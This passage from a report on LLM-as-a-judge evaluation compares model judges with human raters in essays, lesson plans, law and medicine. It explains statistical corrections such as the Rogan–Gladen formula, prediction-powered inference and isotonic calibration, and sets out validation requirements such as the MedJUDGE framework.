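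When the judges scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, the result reversed.

| English test | Judges, range (median) | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater on either test. The study leaves the question open because this comparison was not planned in advance and the measure is sensitive to how it is calculated. For example, the same human scores gave values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed without the judges. Still, the comparison gives no good reason to think that judges are more prone to the halo effect than trained people.

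In a test of six low-priced judge models, scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median halo effect, from 0.31 to 0.16.

### Lesson plans

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI systems that wrote maths and science activities for schools. In one, several agents discussed and revised one another's drafts. Twenty teachers and an unnamed LLM judge scored the activities on a four-item rubric worth 11 points.

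The judge gave every activity full marks for meeting the learning objectives and encouraging active learning. Its averages for the three systems never differed by more than 0.7 points. In their written comments, the teachers strongly preferred the system with the discussion, whose activities they found more creative and closer to ready for the classroom. The researchers conclude that the judge was less discerning than the teachers.

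The scores support this only weakly. For the activities that the teachers saw, the judge's average scores put the three systems in the same order as the teachers' did, but the judge's averages spanned 0.5 points and the teachers' spanned 1.0. The teachers agreed with each other no more than expected by chance, with an overall kappa of −0.02. The rubric had no item for creativity or classroom readiness, so neither the judge nor the teachers could score those qualities.

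### What makes an answer easier to judge?

Criteria that name a specific fact seem to help people agree. Experts were nearly unanimous on the criteria in *ProfBench* but agreed only moderately when marking whole law answers out of ten. The subjects and measures differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the clinical evidence on specific rubrics. It also shows that a criterion can be clear to experts and still mislead a model judge.

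A reference document helps only if the judge uses it to check the answer. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis for the Polish case but still awarded 28 out of 30 points for the answer's legal provisions, for which the committee gave zero.

An agreed standard lets researchers tell whether a model judge is wrong. Trained essay raters share a scale, so researchers could show that most model judges were too harsh. The teachers had no common standard for lesson plans, so researchers could not have used their scores to tell whether the judge was right.

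The evidence is thinnest on whether model judges can distinguish similar legal or financial concepts. None of these studies used the kind of paired test that researchers have run on clinical records. A researcher could adapt that test to law by taking a correct judgment and replacing the legal provision it applies with a similar one. Lawyers would need to confirm that the change made the judgment wrong.

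## How can a judge's errors be measured and corrected for?

If specialists assess a few hundred answers that a judge has also assessed, a developer can estimate the judge's error rates and use them to correct its overall results on thousands of other answers. The developer can then estimate, for example, that about 10% of a system's answers are faulty, but can't tell which ones.

### Correcting the flagged rate

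A judge's flagged rate mixes real faults with false alarms. The true fault rate follows from three other rates:

true fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for LLM judges. Judge B from the 100-answer example flagged 17% of answers, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

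(0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10

The formula recovers the true rate of 10%, but the result is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 15%, the same 17% flag rate implies a fault rate of about 3% (0.02 / 0.65). A false-alarm rate above 17% would give a negative fault rate, which is impossible. An error in the detection rate matters less here, because a rate of 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate only from 10% to 12%. Most of the answers are sound, so the false-alarm rate affects the total number of flags more than the detection rate does.

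*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the judge's own rates. Suppose specialists assess 200 randomly chosen answers and find about 20 faulty, and Judge B assesses a very large number of others. The formula would give a corrected fault rate of 10%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points. The specialists' 200 verdicts alone would give a margin of about 4 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate without the judge.

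This happens because the formula divides by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and a small J magnifies every uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to beat the specialists' labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on sound and faulty answers must be right about 85% of the time when half the answers are faulty, and about 93% when a tenth are. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another general test, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

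### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It measures how far the judge's flagged rate is from the specialists' fault rate on a random sample, then applies that difference to the full set:

estimate = judge's flagged rate on the full set + (specialists' fault rate on the sample − judge's flagged rate on the sample)

Suppose Judge B flags 17% of the full set. On a sample of 200 answers, it flags 36 (18%) and the specialists fail 22 (11%). The estimated failure rate for the full set is 17% + (11% − 18%), or 10%. The developer doesn't need to know the detection rate or the false-alarm rate.

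A refined version, PPI++, starts from the specialists' result and gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = specialists' fault rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flagged rate on the full set − judge's flagged rate on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The method uses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error, so a poor judge has little influence. For Judge B, the best λ is about 0.45.

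The table applies the variance formulas from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) to Judge B, with 200 specialist labels and a very large number of judge verdicts.

| Method | 95% margin around a fault rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| Specialists' labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
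| PPI++ | ±3.4 points |

Specialists working alone would need to provide about 290 labels to match PPI++. Judge B therefore saves them about 90 labels, which is useful, but they still have to provide about 200.

Chen and colleagues found the same order of methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, with only 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Intervals based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts were much narrower, but in several comparisons they never contained the true win rate.

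Prediction-powered inference needs the sample to resemble the full set. Suppose a developer's sample is an old test set in which specialists fail 50% of the answers. Judge B would flag 45% of that set, so the method would add the 5-point difference to the 17% that the judge flags in the full set and report a fault rate of 22%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 10%, as Lee and colleagues point out, because it takes only the judge's error rates from the sample, not the proportion of faulty answers. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both sets. Rates measured on planted errors, for example, may not apply to the errors a real system makes.

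### Separate labels for each system and task

A judge can have different error rates on different systems' answers. Suppose two systems each have a true fault rate of 10%, and Judge B's false-alarm rate is 10% on the first and 15% on the second, perhaps because the second writes in an unfamiliar style. Judge B would flag 17% of the first system's answers and 21.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the first system's error rates would give estimated fault rates of 10% and 16%, so two equally good systems would appear 6 points apart.

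*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go wrong. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, and Mistral Large judged the answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. But the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than guessing.

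| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −13 points (−17 to −8) |
| Formula, same error rates for both | −33 points (−49 to −19) |
| Formula, separate error rates | 0 points (−64 to +53) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +15 points (+6 to +24) |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse, yet produced an interval that made it look reliable. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points when the models were almost level. Shared rates can therefore mislead even when the difference in J is not significant. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system, and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low or differs between systems.

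The correction a judge needs can also change with the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 awarded answers to difficult published cases 71% of the available marks on average, while physicians awarded 88%. On real emergency cases, it awarded 82% and physicians awarded 78%. A developer who corrected the emergency scores by adding the 17-point gap from the published cases would report an average of 99%.

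### The calibrated LLM jury

Scores on a scale need a different correction. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) used 300 cases from public hospitals in South Africa. Panels of two physicians or two paediatricians diagnosed each case. The panels then scored 330 other diagnoses against their own, 300 from language models and 30 from the treating doctors. They rated each from 1 to 5 on the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis, the reasoning and the patient's safety, although the treating doctors' reasoning was not on record.

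The LLM jury consisted of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Each model received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as a reference, and the jury's score was the average of the three models' scores. The jury scored about 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the panels but ranked the diagnoses similarly, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68. When a second set of panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses, their scores had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.40 with the first panels' scores, though these estimates have wide margins of error because the sample was so small.

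The researchers corrected the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the panel score that fits it best, while never turning a higher raw score into a lower corrected one. For example, if the panels gave an average of 3.1 to diagnoses that o3 had scored 2, a 2 from o3 would become 3.1. If the panels' average was lower for diagnoses scored 3 than for those scored 2, the method would give both groups the same corrected score. The researchers fitted a separate curve for each model and type of score, 12 in all, and tested the curves on diagnoses left out of the fitting.

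| Score | Jury's raw average compared with panels | Typical error, before and after | Weighted kappa, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | −0.89 | 1.37 → 1.00 | 0.44 → 0.54 |
| Differential diagnosis | −1.27 | 1.72 → 1.14 | 0.22 → 0.39 |
| Reasoning | −1.00 | 1.51 → 1.05 | 0.40 → 0.50 |
| Safety | −0.93 | 1.67 → 1.33 | 0.33 → 0.36 |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors. Calibration removed the average difference, but most of the improvement came simply from raising the scores. Adding 0.89 to every diagnosis score would have cut the typical error to about 1.04, almost as low as the 1.00 that the curves achieved.

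A typical error of at least one point on a five-point scale is still large for a single diagnosis, but averages over many diagnoses were more dependable. Kendall's tau between the jury's and the panels' rankings of eight systems was 0.78 before calibration and 0.82 after. The jury models scored diagnoses from their own companies' models at most 0.04 points higher than others, which makes it safer to use the same curves for every system.

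Rouillard and colleagues also counted dangerous misses, where the panel gave a diagnosis 1 or 2 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The jury missed 4.2% of the diagnoses that the panels considered dangerous, and the second panels missed 16.7%. The second figure reflects a handful of errors at most, because those panels scored only 30 diagnoses. The jury's figure comes from its raw scores, which were low. Calibration raises its safety scores, so the researchers would need to recount the misses before using the corrected scores as a safety check.

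The jury still needed a panel's diagnosis for every case, so it reduced only the work of scoring. It did this by reusing each panel diagnosis to grade several models, and went on to score 2,734 more model diagnoses of the same 300 cases.

### Training on a few labels

Developers can also use specialists' labels to train the judge instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Buckley and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians on 92% of answers to the difficult published cases, up from 82% before training. On a task with a 19-point rubric, training on 93 scored answers to two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%. Putting physician-scored examples in the prompt, or using them to optimise the prompt, improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

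Most of the physicians' scores were high, so a judge could do well in training by always predicting a high score. The researchers prevented this by showing the judge rare scores more often. Without that step, weighted kappa on one task fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although plain agreement hardly changed.

A judge trained on or calibrated against specialists' scores can copy the specialists' mistakes. Buckley and colleagues suspect that PrecepTron gave one borderline diagnosis the top mark because the physician whose scores it learned from was lenient. In the South African study, one panel marked a diagnosis as dangerous for omitting tuberculosis, although the diagnosis included it.

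### What MedJUDGE asks of a validation

After reviewing 49 healthcare studies, Li, Akhtar and colleagues proposed MedJUDGE, a framework with stricter requirements for uses that pose more risk to patients. The lowest tier covers research and teaching, the middle tier covers uses where a person must check the result before it affects care, and the highest covers uses where the result may directly influence care.

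The requirements concern validity, safety and accountability. For validity, the judging format should suit the task, and the judge should preferably come from a different model family than the system it assesses. For safety, the judge's scores must stay stable when the order of the material or the scoring scale changes, and the judge must not favour longer outputs. Higher tiers also test whether the judge shows demographic bias, distinguishes minor errors from life-threatening ones, and remains stable over time. For accountability, specialists must validate the judge and staff must monitor it after deployment. The middle tier requires specialists from several sites, and the highest also requires another institution to reproduce the validation result.

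Few of the 49 studies came close to this.

| Check | Studies that included it |
|---|---|
| Any human evaluators | 36 |
| Any test for bias | 13 |
| Order of answers | 3 |
| Self-preference | 2 |
| Length of answers | 1 |
| Demographic bias | 1 |
| Scoring format | 0 |
| Severity of errors | 0 |
| Stability over time | 0 |

The 36 studies with human evaluators had a median of three evaluators, and only five studies had 20 or more. Only seven studies used pairwise judging, where answer order matters most, so the figure for answer order is less worrying than it looks. Only one study involved routine clinical use.

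MedJUDGE also requires the whole judging system's error rate to be below 30%, 10% or 5%, depending on the tier. Li, Akhtar and colleagues present these limits as starting points that still need testing. An overall error rate has the same weakness as percent agreement, since a judge that passes every answer would meet the strictest limit whenever fewer than 5% of answers are faulty. The framework's test for severity should detect such a judge, but separate limits on missed faults and false alarms would do so more directly.

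### Three uses of a judge

How reliable a judge must be depends on what happens after its verdict.

| Use | What the judge needs | What the developer can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking versions of one system | The same error rates on every version | A constant bias |
| Sorting answers for human review | A high detection rate | False alarms, if staff have time to check them |
| Deciding alone | A high detection rate and few false alarms | Only errors that are acceptable without human review |

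Suppose Judge B is used to rank two versions of a model, and the new version cuts the true fault rate from 10% to 7%. Judge B would flag 14.9% of the new version's answers, down from 17%. Detecting this 2.1-point gap reliably would take about 4,800 verdicts per version, while specialists could detect the true 3-point gap with about 1,400, but Judge B's verdicts are cheap. A change in the judge's error rates is a greater danger. If the new version's style raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 12.3%, Judge B would flag 17% of both versions' answers and miss the improvement.

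When a judge flags answers for staff to review, the staff can correct its false alarms but not the faults it misses. In 10,000 answers with 1,000 faults, Judge B would flag 1,700 answers, 800 of them faulty. Staff would read 17% of the answers and find 80% of the faults, while reading the same number at random would find only 17%. The other 200 faults would be among the 8,300 unflagged answers, so staff should also check a sample of those.

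Rouillard and colleagues had the jury compare several models' diagnoses of hospital cases with the treating doctors' diagnosis, then sent many of the cases with low safety scores to the expert panels. The panels disagreed with the treating doctors in 137 of the 300 cases they reviewed, and more often when the jury's score was low. A hospital could use such scores to decide which cases to review first, but it would need to know how many wrong diagnoses receive high scores.

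If Judge B decided alone, it would let 200 faulty answers through and reject 900 sound ones. Correcting its flagged rate wouldn't help, because each patient receives an individual answer, not an average. In the Essen audit, even the judge with the highest detection rate missed a tenth of serious errors. When faults are rare, most of a judge's warnings may also be wrong. Pakull and colleagues argue that a hospital should base its threshold for using a judge on how the judge's errors would change decisions.

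Zhu shows how a judge's errors affect pass-or-fail decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 90% to 96% of the time on the short science answers when the pass mark was between four and seven items out of ten. Because it was lenient towards missing items, it passed some answers that should have failed, but it rarely failed answers that should have passed.

### Which answers should specialists check?

To estimate a fault rate, specialists need to check a random sample of answers from each system being compared. If they check only the answers the judge flagged, they learn how many flags are right but nothing about the faults the judge missed. They should also assess the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, which could influence their own.

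A developer can make the sample more efficient by choosing flagged and unflagged answers separately and weighting the results. Suppose specialists check 100 of each for Judge B. They would find faults in about 47% of the flagged answers and 2.4% of the unflagged ones. Flagged answers make up 17% of the full set, so the estimated fault rate is:

(0.17 × 0.47) + (0.83 × 0.024) ≈ 0.10

The margin of error would be about 3 points, slightly narrower than with PPI++ and 200 random labels. This figure is approximate because the sample of unflagged answers would contain only two or three faults. If missed faults could seriously harm patients, specialists should check more of the unflagged answers.

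The sample should also cover many different cases, because labels on ten answers to the same question provide less information than labels on answers to ten different questions. Zhu had 1,800 verdicts from Haiku, but they came from only 13 questions, and the errors clustered in a few of them. Allowing for this clustering, the 95% interval for the share of missing items that Haiku accepted was 5.5% to 15.5%.

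### Why a new judge version needs fresh validation

The essay study showed that an update can change a judge's verdicts even if the prompt and rubric stay the same, so error rates measured on the old version may no longer apply. Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that companies often update their models without announcing it. They recommend keeping the same version where possible, repeating the full validation before adopting a new one, and regularly testing the judge on the same set of cases with known answers.

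As Fiedler explains, a developer can validate a new judge without new labels by running it on answers that specialists have already assessed and recalculating its error rates. The old labels are less useful when the system being judged changes, because the new system may make different mistakes, so specialists need to assess some of its answers. Specialists also need to review the old labels when clinical guidelines change, since an answer that was correct last year may now be wrong.
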